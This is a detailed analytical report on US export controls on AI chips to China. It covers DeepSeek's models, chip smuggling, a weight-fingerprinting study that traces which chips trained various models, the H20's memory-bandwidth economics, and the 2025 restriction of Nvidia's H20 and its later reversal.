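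Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models, but ones that were "7-10 months older". He also thought its low cost was normal. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about as good as a Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained on half the budget. On those estimates, training a model as good as V3 a year after Sonnet should cost an eighth of what Sonnet did. V3 cost closer to a fifth. Amodei runs a competitor and chose these estimates himself, but CSIS also concluded that DeepSeek was following the existing trend and was surprising because a Chinese company had done it.

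People also disagreed about what the controls were for. Amodei wrote that he did not believe anyone had designed them to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. This is hard to reconcile with the history of the 2022 rule, whose designers expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017. By their standard, the rule failed, and V3 is some of the best evidence. But the failure was in a particular threshold, which BIS had replaced 14 months before V3 came out.

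CSIS disputed the idea that the controls caused the innovation, arguing that American and Chinese developers were all pursuing efficiency anyway because it saves money. The controls probably affected which methods DeepSeek looked for, but it is much harder to show that they made DeepSeek better overall. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, didn't think they had. In July 2024 he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

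Liang's remarks are also hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that DeepSeek did not have substantially fewer resources than American companies. If Amodei was right, the controls had done little to hold DeepSeek back by January 2025, and the case for keeping them had to depend on their later effects.

### Did the controls just need more time?

Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy at the Pentagon's AI center, argued in his March 2025 CSIS report on DeepSeek that V3 reflected the flawed rule of 2022 and that the corrected rule of 2023 had yet to show its effects. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally until October 2023, and chips keep working for years. A ban on new purchases does not affect an existing cluster until its owner wants a bigger one.

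He also argued that efficiency would not reduce the need for chips. When something becomes cheaper to use, people often use so much more of it that total consumption rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox. After R1, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon announced plans to raise their spending on AI chips and data centers by nearly 50%, and the price of renting H100s from Amazon went up. DeepSeek suffered outages and stopped accepting new users for a time. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely.

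Those who argued that the controls would take time to work predicted that Chinese developers would run short of chips as their needs grew. Without that prediction, their argument could excuse almost any disappointing result. By mid-2025 there was some evidence that the prediction was right. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* described slowdowns, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese AI companies. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, admitted that its new model Kimi K2 was very slow, and DeepSeek had reportedly postponed a release to avoid the same trouble. The article also suggested that scarce chips help to explain why Chinese companies publish their models, since foreign companies with more chips can then serve customers that a developer like DeepSeek can't.

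The prediction assumed, however, that the stricter rule would keep the newer chips out of China. According to CSIS, large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. Journalists at The Information, a technology publication, interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of more than $100 million in sales to China.

### Does efficiency make chip controls more important?

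Amodei argued that DeepSeek's success made the controls "even more existentially important". The logic starts from a simple product:

effective compute = chips × efficiency

DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too, on many more chips. If a new technique doubles everyone's efficiency, 200,000 H100s do the work of 400,000, and DeepSeek's 24,500 do the work of 49,000. The ratio stays at about eight to one, but the difference doubles from 175,500 to 351,000. Amodei expected companies to use every efficiency gain to build stronger models, as they had before. He forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. On that view, whoever had millions of chips would have the most powerful AI, and efficiency would only make each chip more valuable.

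This works if the goal is to stay ahead, but much less well if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, as many of the dangers on BIS's own lists do. A model that can help someone design a weapon is still dangerous when an American company has a better one. Suppose training such a model takes 16,000 chips this year. At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, it would take 4,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. Efficiency gains therefore steadily weaken the controls against such threats, and cutting a country's chips to a quarter delays it by about one year.

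The argument also assumes that a lead in compute produces a lead in models that rivals can't easily copy. On January 29, 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a technique called distillation. CSIS considered the evidence strong because early DeepSeek models often identified themselves as ChatGPT. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, since a model could also learn to do this from the many ChatGPT outputs posted on the internet. Still, if distillation works well, a company with few chips can gain some of the capabilities that its rivals needed many chips to develop, and restricting chip sales doesn't prevent this.

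Amodei was also confident about enforcement. He wrote that $1 billion of smuggling can be hidden but $10 billion hardly can, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. But by late 2026, Fernholz reported in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that about two million advanced chips entered China through concealed routes in 2024 and 2025. At $20,000 each, they would be worth $40 billion. Either the estimate includes many cheaper chips or Amodei was badly wrong about how much trade smugglers could hide.

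### What it meant for the H20

The immediate question in Washington was whether Nvidia should still be allowed to sell the H20 to China, and both sides could use DeepSeek's releases to support their case.

R1 was the important model for those who wanted to ban the H20. A reasoning model writes far more text per answer than an ordinary one, so it needs much more inference. Inference depends heavily on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from memory, and the H20 had more of it than even the H100. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, equivalent to about 150,000 H100s by TPP but about 1.2 million by memory bandwidth. Amodei said that H20s were probably part of DeepSeek's stock and that the government should ban them. In a report, the House of Representatives' China committee called DeepSeek a national security threat and accused it of breaking export rules,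 according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

Opponents of a ban could use the same facts to argue that it would achieve nothing. Nvidia had said that DeepSeek's work complied with the export rules. If a Chinese company could come close to the leading American models with legal chips and good engineering, refusing to sell it a weaker chip would cost Nvidia revenue without stopping the next model. And if scarcity drives Chinese companies to become more efficient and to buy from Huawei, a ban would backfire by encouraging both.

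The two sides were partly talking about different activities. V3 was evidence about training, but the H20 mattered mostly for inference. Someone could accept everything the sellers said about V3 and still think a million H20s would let Chinese companies run their models for many more people.

### What Chinese developers trained on afterward

Later reports suggest that Chinese developers still went to great lengths to get leading chips, which they should have had little reason to do if DeepSeek had shown the chips were unnecessary. Until late 2026, though, these reports rested on unnamed sources. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* described DeepSeek developing its next major model on several thousand chips from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia could not sell Blackwell chips to China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has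 Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarized the allegation that companies set up the chips in data centers in countries where they were legal, waited for the server suppliers to inspect them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Nvidia called such reports "far-fetched", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports*.

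In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its new model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*, the official expected the company to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing the model.

The company does not seem to have removed them all. On November 12, 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the research group Unemployment Labs, published a study of the weights of Chinese open models. Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, and a single starting number, the seed, determines their sequence. The chip splits this job among parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files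 Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example of the effect. With 48 workers, the first worker's numbers land in positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, the same numbers land in positions 1, 41 and 81.

Training then changes most of the numbers, but a few stay the same, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged numbers. He found layouts matching Blackwell chips in six models released since April 2026: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax's M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips.

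He then ran the software on real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights exactly, and an H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for V3, where an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to the Russian-language *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it gave the right answer every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* (2026). But the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same pattern, so the V3 result is consistent with DeepSeek's statement that it used H800s but can't confirm it.

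The method identifies the chip that created the starting values, but a developer could in principle have moved the model to other hardware afterward. A specially configured AMD chip can also produce the Blackwell layout, though DePue ruled this out for V4-Flash and thought it very unlikely for the others. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, noted that DePue had published his code and that unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but that no outside group had yet repeated all the tests on physical chips. The exact matches on real hardware are hard to explain by chance, so the finding about V4-Flash in particular looks solid.

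The weights contain no information about where the chips were. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quoted the researchers as saying they had not established whether anyone had violated export controls. At the time, Chinese companies could apparently still legally rent Blackwell chips in foreign data centers. Moonshot may have done more than rent chips legally. Fernholz noted that White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios, citing US intelligence, had said the company used banned chips.

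The study is evidence against the view that clever engineering had made the best chips unnecessary, because even DeepSeek, the company most celebrated for its engineering, moved to Blackwell. The study's rough estimate is that V4-Pro took 3,000 Blackwell chips two to three months. That is 4 to 7 million chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million on slower chips for V3. The researchers were not confident in these counts, but the increase is in the direction Allen and Amodei had predicted. The study also shows that the 2023 thresholds were not keeping the best chips away from Chinese developers, at least not from these four companies.

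Other Chinese companies appear to have had less access. According to Soha, the latest models that DePue examined from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi, Zhipu and StepFun still matched Hopper. Meituan, a delivery company, said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model on specialized Chinese chips. But Epoch AI's best guess in *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pretraining large models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), an audit of the 4,000 most downloaded open models, found that developers rarely disclose their training hardware. Zhipu was the only notable developer that the audit could record using Huawei's Ascend chips.

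### How far behind the Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap by how many months ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese ones do now. In January 2025 Amodei put it at 7 to 10 months, but he was one executive judging one model. In March 2025 CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones from mid-2024, which implies a gap of roughly half a year when R1 was released. The gap could look much smaller on single tests. In July 2025, according to Mint, Moonshot's Kimi K2 outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at coding and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus on science knowledge.

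These gaps are small next to the difference in computing power. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that the United States had five times China's AI supercomputing capacity, and credited the controls. But months and multiples measure different things, and growth rates connect them. Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the compute behind leading models was growing 4.6-fold a year and the efficiency of training methods threefold, which together make 13.8-fold. If China follows the same path with R times less compute, it arrives later by:

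delay in years = ln R ÷ ln 13.8

For R = 5 the delay is about 7 months, and for the eightfold difference between xAI's cluster and DeepSeek's stock it is between 9 and 10 months. This calculation is crude, since it treats compute as the only difference between the two countries, but it fits Amodei's estimate quite well. It also suggests why a large advantage in chips never looked like a large advantage in models. While the technology moves this fast, a fivefold lead in compute puts a country little more than half a year ahead.

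By the same formula, halving a fivefold difference would cut the delay to about four months. Chinese companies may have narrowed the difference by obtaining smuggled chips and using chips in foreign data centers. Distillation and published research could also close part of the gap without new chips. Scores on particular tests may also make the Chinese models look closer than they are.

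## Why was the H20 restricted in April 2025?

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. The chip was below every threshold BIS had published in 2023, but those thresholds measured arithmetic performance, and the people calling for a restriction that spring were mostly worried about memory.

### Why memory limits how fast a model can write

A language model handles a request in two stages. It reads the whole prompt at once, then writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, use each of them about once, and then fetch them all again for the next token. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, derive a simple ceiling from this for a chip that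 serves one user:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

A model with 70 billion weights at 4 bits each fills 35 gigabytes, and a chip has to read all of it to write each token. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 96 tokens a second, or about 70 words. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 114 tokens a second, or about 85 words.

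The H100's much greater arithmetic power doesn't help here, because memory limits both chips to far fewer tokens a second than their arithmetic would allow. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. The H20 could do the arithmetic for about 2,100 tokens a second and the H100 for about 14,100.

This is only an upper limit. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured an H100 running a small model for one user and found that it reached 27% of its peak memory bandwidth. Reading the prompt, unlike writing the response, is limited by arithmetic speed, because the chip can use each weight it fetches for thousands of prompt tokens. The H20 is slow at arithmetic. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, calculated that 16 H20s would need at least 256 milliseconds to read a prompt of about 8,000 tokens into a model the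 size of DeepSeek's V3, while 16 H100s would need about 38.

The claim that the H20 was better than the H100 at inference goes back to *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), which SemiAnalysis published before mass production began. It put the H20's advantage at over 20%, about the same as its advantage in memory bandwidth. Somala's *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 essay that made the fullest case for a restriction, kept the important condition that the advantage holds at small batch sizes, when a chip serves few users at once. The Institute for Progress dropped this condition in *The H20 Problem*, published on April 15, and wrote simply that the H20 was 20% faster at inference.

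Commercial services usually process many users' requests in one batch, and the H20's advantage seems to disappear there. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025), an AI research group's report on how the Chinese company Ant Group runs DeepSeek's R1, gives 16,500 input tokens and 5,700 output tokens a second for each server of eight H20s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) gives 52,300 and 22,300 for each server of eight H100s, between three and four times as much. The comparison is rough and probably unfair to the H20s, which were handling inputs twice as long. Still, the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, the official measure, so the H20 did about twice as well relative to the H100 as TPP would suggest.

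### Why inference counted for more in 2025

In February 2024 Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, estimated that about 40% of the use of Nvidia's chips was for inference, up from 10% six or seven years earlier. Reasoning models, which give much longer answers, came later. IFP cited analysts who expected inference to use 4.5 times as much compute as training by 2026.

Inference had also become part of building models. Developers use finished models to write training data for new ones, and reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt many problems. Somala also pointed to AI agents, which call a model repeatedly during a task. He argued for acting early because a chip stays useful for inference long after it is too slow for training, so China could use every H20 it received for years.

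If old chips remain good enough for inference, the A800s, H800s and roughly one million H20s already in China would remain useful too, so a restriction in 2025 could slow the growth of China's inference capacity but not reduce the existing capacity. Somala also noted that DeepSeek had found a way to shrink the working memory a model needs for its context by over 90%, which makes shorter tasks depend more on arithmetic and less on memory bandwidth.

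### Were Chinese buyers already breaking a rule?

IFP also made a legal argument based on a separate rule, which since 2022 had restricted sales of much weaker chips, including the H20, if they were going into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations a second, or 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that 2,703 H20s would reach the 32-bit threshold and fit into about 15,300 cubic feet, including aisles.

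ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips at IFP's assumed price of $12,000 each. To stay under the limit, the three companies would have had to spread the chips over 494 separate clusters. Companies rarely build that way, because large clusters are more efficient, so IFP concluded that at least some of the chips would end up in illegal supercomputers. That inference is reasonable and hardly depends on the exact figures. IFP was less fair when it called the order more than six times as large as xAI's cluster. This is true of the number of chips, but the two were about equal in TPP.

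There is much less evidence for the claim that Tencent had probably already broken the rule. Tencent's code repository for its Hunyuan-Large model mentioned H20s, but the instructions covered only fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining and takes less computing power. IFP calculated from the reported size of the training run that a cluster below the limit would have needed 4 to 9 months. DeepSeek had trained a similar model in under two months, so IFP thought Tencent had probably used a larger cluster.

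The calculation depends on what counts as a 32-bit operation. IFP used the H20's speed of 74 trillion operations a second in TF32, a less precise Nvidia format that stands in for ordinary 32-bit numbers. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H20 performs 44 trillion operations a second, which raises the limit to about 4,500 chips. A cluster of that size could have trained Hunyuan-Large in 67 to 151 days. IFP gives these figures in a footnote, although they contradict its main text.

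IFP also accused DeepSeek of a likely breach, but the answer again depends on the number format. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 137 quadrillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit format, which is under the limit, or about 1,000 quadrillion in TF32, which is five times the limit. IFP was too confident in saying that Tencent was "very likely in breach".

IFP recommended that BIS immediately stop the orders by sending the seller a private notice called an is-informed letter, and then write a rule limiting memory bandwidth. It pointed out that BIS already controlled high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but not the same memory attached to a chip like the H20.

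### From reprieve to restriction

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had jointly called for controls on the H20 in February. Chinese companies expected controls, which helps explain the size of their orders.

On April 4, Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. Feng and Allyn (2025) reported for NPR, in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner*, that officials had prepared a restriction for months and could have issued it that week, but the White House put it on hold after the dinner. They cited two anonymous sources, one of whom linked the change to Nvidia's promise of new investment in American AI data centers. The reporters could not establish whether Huang had spoken to Trump at the event. A third source said that BIS, which had lost many senior staff in February, was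 also short of staff to do the work.

NPR published the story on April 9, the same day the government told Nvidia about the license requirement. On April 14 the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia announced plans that day to build up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States over four years. It disclosed the restriction to investors on April 15. Before then, it had not warned some of its biggest customers, according to a Reuters report cited by the trade publication DCD.

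Nobody in government publicly explained the apparent reversal. NPR's sources may have had outdated information, or officials may have changed their minds within days. Nvidia's investment promises did not keep the H20 free of controls in April.

### What the notice covered

Most public information about the notice comes from Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to investors. The license requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched "the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". BIS had stopped using interconnect bandwidth, the speed of the links between chips, as a test in 2023. The requirement applied to sales to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and the other countries in Country Group D:5, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of them.

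This was the first time the government had restricted finished AI chips because of how fast they read from memory. But it told Nvidia it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and BIS's thresholds for a supercomputer cover only computing capacity and volume, not memory speed. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, Reuters) reports that the H20's fast links to memory and to other chips could make it useful for building a supercomputer. Officials probably also relied on the supercomputer rule because it was convenient. It was already in force, so they could act on it by letter, while openly limiting inference chips would have required a new regulation.

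IFP proposed much the same route, but its paper came out six days after the first notice, so it can't have prompted the notice. IFP later added a note saying the government had found that H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule, but Nvidia's filing mentions only a risk.

A Commerce Department spokesperson told reporters that the new requirement also covered AMD's MI308 data center chip and equivalent products. The department never published the requirement as a rule, and BIS left the TPP and density thresholds unchanged, so a company that read only the regulations would have concluded that it could still sell H20s freely. A published rule would also have had to give numbers, whereas by Nvidia's account the limit was whatever the H20 itself achieved. It is not clear what "combination" would have meant for a chip slightly slower than the H20 on both measures. The government could also reverse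 the restriction without a new rule, by granting licenses.

### Who paid for it

Nvidia first forecast a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments. The actual charge, for the quarter ending April 27, was $4.5 billion because Nvidia reused about $1 billion of materials (Sternlicht, 2025, *Nvidia's chips are among the world's hottest commodities*, Fortune).

Nvidia's lost H20 sales were larger than its $4.5 billion charge. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8.0 billion in sales the following quarter. These total $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion of reported orders, so the notice probably stopped about two thirds of those orders. Adding the charge to the lost sales would count some of the damage twice, because much of the charge is the cost of the same undelivered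 chips.

AMD took a charge of about $800 million in its second quarter, which pushed it into an operating loss (AMD, 2025). Nvidia's charge was more than five times as large in dollars, but each company's charge was roughly 10% of its quarterly revenue.

Nvidia could afford the loss. Its revenue that quarter was $44.1 billion, up 69% from a year earlier, and it earned $18.8 billion in profit. But it had much more reason to fight this restriction than the one in 2023, when it could sell the banned chips to other customers. The H20 had no other customers. Sternlicht quoted Matthew Bryson, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, who said the chips went to China "because everyone would choose something better". A product designed to fit just under a legal limit is useful mainly in the market where that limit applies, so if the government lowers the limit, the unsold stock loses most of its value.

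IFP had argued that a ban would cost Nvidia little, because the company could sell every chip it could get made and would use the freed factory capacity for other customers. That is plausible over a year or two, and Nvidia forecast $45.0 billion of revenue for the next quarter even without the H20. But it could not turn finished H20s into anything else, and it would lose Chinese customers it might not easily win back.

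The benefits of the restriction were spread much more thinly. If it worked, everyone in the United States would be slightly safer, and American cloud companies might get their next chips a little sooner. Nvidia stood to gain billions of dollars if the government dropped the restriction, and no company stood to lose that much. Nvidia also needed licenses for only one product, while Oracle and the other opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule had needed the government to abandon a whole system of country caps. After a reversal, any H20s that Nvidia had already written off and could still sell would be almost pure profit. In June, Harsh Kumar, an analyst at Piper Sandler, told Fortune that Nvidia seemed to see "a pathway" for selling the chip to China again.

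## What arguments and pressures brought the H20 back in July 2025?

The H20 came back in stages, without BIS changing any published rule. On July 14, 2025, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the chip in China again and that the government had promised to grant the licenses. Officials started reviewing applications in late July. The Commerce Department issued the first licenses on August 8, after Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue (Oelofse, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*). On August 27, Nvidia told investors that it had not yet shipped any H20s under these licenses.

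The license requirement from April stayed in place throughout. Officials had only decided to say yes.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, explained the decision in interviews on July 15. They argued that selling the H20 was good policy in itself, and they also described it as part of a trade bargain with China. The policy arguments, several of which Huang had been making for months, would apply even if the United States needed nothing from China.

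### Keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's software

Most AI programmers write for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and much of that work does not run on Huawei's Ascend chips until someone adapts it. Chinese companies have little reason to adapt it while they can buy H20s, but losing access to them forces the change. Once their engineers have fixed the bugs, Huawei has a working alternative to offer everyone else, including customers outside China, because so many Chinese models are open. According to The Telegraph (India)'s *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*, Huang told Trump that American chips should be the global standard and that leaving the Chinese market to local rivals was a grave mistake.

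Lutnick put it more crudely, saying he wanted to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (NTD, *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*, 2025). Bessent worried that other countries would install Chinese chips in place of American ones, creating a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's program of building infrastructure abroad.

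For this to work, Chinese companies have to be free to choose their chips, and they must not prepare to switch to Huawei while they buy from Nvidia. In his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen (2025) argued that no American policy would persuade China to stop trying to replace American chips. Years before the United States restricted any AI chip, the Communist Party's Central Office had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, pointed out that soon after Trump allowed the sales, Beijing told its regulators to look for "loopholes and back doors" in Nvidia's chips (*Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*). By December 2025, Sacks himself was saying that China was rejecting Nvidia's stronger H200 in favor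 of its own chips (Transport Topics, *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*).

Huang also undercut the argument. Asked whether the Chinese military would use Nvidia's chips, he said it would not take the risk because Washington could cut off the supply at any time: "They simply can't rely on it." Alibaba and Tencent faced the same risk. The April restriction had come without a grace period, even for orders Nvidia had already accepted, so every Chinese buyer had just seen how fast the supply could stop. A sensible company in that position would buy H20s and also adapt its software to Ascend.

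The argument is stronger outside China. If Chinese developers write their open models for Nvidia first, users in Brazil or Indonesia can run them more easily on Nvidia's chips. That is a real advantage for American companies, but a much smaller one than keeping China dependent.

### Selling a chip that is behind the frontier

Lutnick called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip. Sacks called it "a heavily deprecated chip" and said the United States still had a policy of not selling China its most advanced chips. A month earlier, while defending the restriction, Bessent had told Congress that the H20 was "a very upper-end chip but not the highest-end chip".

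Rank within Nvidia's product range says little about danger, because buyers use these chips by the thousand. Nvidia told investors in August that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased. At about $12,000 each, the price that the Institute for Progress had assumed, that is 167,000 to 417,000 chips:

417,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 62,000 H100s by TPP

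The same chips equal about 500,000 H100s by memory bandwidth. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped Poland at 49,900 H100s over three years. At the top of Nvidia's range, China could have bought the equivalent of more than that in three months, even by the measure on which the H20 compares worst with the H100.

The buyer needs more chips to do the same arithmetic, and so more electricity and networking. But old chips can still be useful. Allen cited Google's report that even its eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use.

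Bessent offered a better version of the argument when he said that the United States would approve the sales if it judged that Huawei and others "already have an equivalent chip". If Huawei can supply something just as good, China may gain very little from the sale compared with what it would have anyway.

That depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and Bessent spoke only of whether it had an equivalent chip. Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion of H20s that spring, which suggests they couldn't get as many equivalent chips at home. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources "the most severe problem".

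The two arguments are also hard to make together, because the H20 has to be good enough that Chinese developers prefer it to Huawei's chips, yet not good enough to help them much. Lutnick's solution was to stay one step ahead of what China can build, "so they keep buying our chips" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). The 2023 thresholds were fixed numbers, whereas a limit set just above Huawei's best product rises every time Huawei improves, and the seller can ask to export a stronger chip on the grounds that the last one is no longer competitive.

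### Lost sales, research budgets and scarce chips

Critics of the controls also argue that revenue from China pays for research that keeps American companies ahead. Huang said $15 billion of sales were at stake, and later estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion. Chip design has high fixed costs, so selling more chips lowers the design cost per chip, and a rival that takes over the lost market gets the same benefit.

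Nvidia's accounts don't support the claim that the lost sales were limiting its research. In the quarter after the restriction, H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, but total revenue still rose to $46.7 billion, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). The company returned $10 billion to shareholders that quarter, more than the $8 billion of H20 sales it had expected to lose, and its board approved another $60 billion of share purchases. It also raised its planned growth in operating expenses for the year from the mid-30% range to the high-30% range. The argument is stronger for AMD, whose charge for unsold chips had pushed it into an operating loss, and it may be stronger for Nvidia in a year when demand elsewhere is weak.

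Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, had a different objection, that American companies and universities were waiting months or even years for chips while the administration gave priority to sending them to China. Huang had said that the H20 had no alternative buyers (Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025)), but by August Nvidia had sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China that needed no license. Warren's objection therefore has some force even for the H20s already in Nvidia's warehouse. It is stronger for newly made H20s, since they need memory and factory time that could go into other chips.

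Huang has since moved toward this position. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he listed as a principle that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. In 2025 Congress considered writing a similar priority into law through the GAIN AI Act, which failed.

### Would a ban speed up Chinese chipmaking?

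Huang told Trump that restrictions would backfire by pushing China's technology companies toward self-reliance. Sacks said that H20 sales would take market share from Huawei. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, made the same case two weeks later, according to *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism* (Pan, 2025). When Alibaba spends money on H20s instead of Huawei's chips, Huawei has less money to design its next chip and learns less from making and selling in volume. Huang said in May that the controls had already cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50%.

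Allen accepts part of this. He considers the evidence strong that the April 2018 US cutoff of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and later controls made Chinese leaders and companies want their own chips more. In 2019 Yangtze Memory, a large memory-chip maker, put more than 800 people to work full time on removing American technology from its supply chain, although no significant US control applied to it at the time.

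But China's desire for a chip industry doesn't mean it can build one. Allen compared chips with solar cells and electric cars. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, and Tesla helped Chinese suppliers learn to make electric car parts, yet China came to dominate solar manufacturing and now has some of the world's strongest electric car companies. In advanced chips, its leading manufacturer has been stuck for years at an older generation of production technology because it can't buy the best machines. Allen also read a 2024 analysis by the research firm Bernstein as evidence that the complexity of each market and technology predicts China's progress better than export controls do.

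He added that if the United States offered China its nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. He admitted the example was extreme, and it fits Huang's argument only in part. It is a good guide to how a government will treat a technology it considers strategic, but Huang was mainly talking about what Tencent's engineers would buy the following year.

Judging by the Yangtze Memory case, this argument was a better reason not to restrict the H20 in April than to release it in July. The company acted because it feared being cut off. By July every Chinese chip buyer had that fear, and a license that officials could stop granting at any time would not remove it.

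### Huang's access to the president

Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. But Meta spent $26.3 million and Amazon $17.9 million. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, put the 2025 total for eight large technology companies at $71 million, of which Nvidia's share would be about 7%. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reported that Anthropic, which favored strict controls, lobbied on export controls and the GAIN AI Act, and that its quarterly lobbying spending reached $1 million for the first time that fall.

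Huang's personal access to Trump mattered much more. The two first met in January 2025. Trump later called Huang at night to consult him on major policy decisions, and frequently overruled officials who raised concerns about him, according to *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*, a Wall Street Journal investigation published by Hindustan Times.

Mint's *Nvidia CEO buys his way out of the trade battle* gives the most detailed account of the H20 decision, based on interviews with officials in both countries and people close to Nvidia. In its explanation of the White House's apparent reversal in April, Huang told Trump at the Mar-a-Lago dinner that the H20 was no threat to national security, and promised the American investment that Nvidia later announced. Afterward Elon Musk, who was then close to Trump and had his own AI company, told the president that any advanced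 chip in Chinese hands threatened American supremacy. Musk and officials who were worried about national security won the argument.

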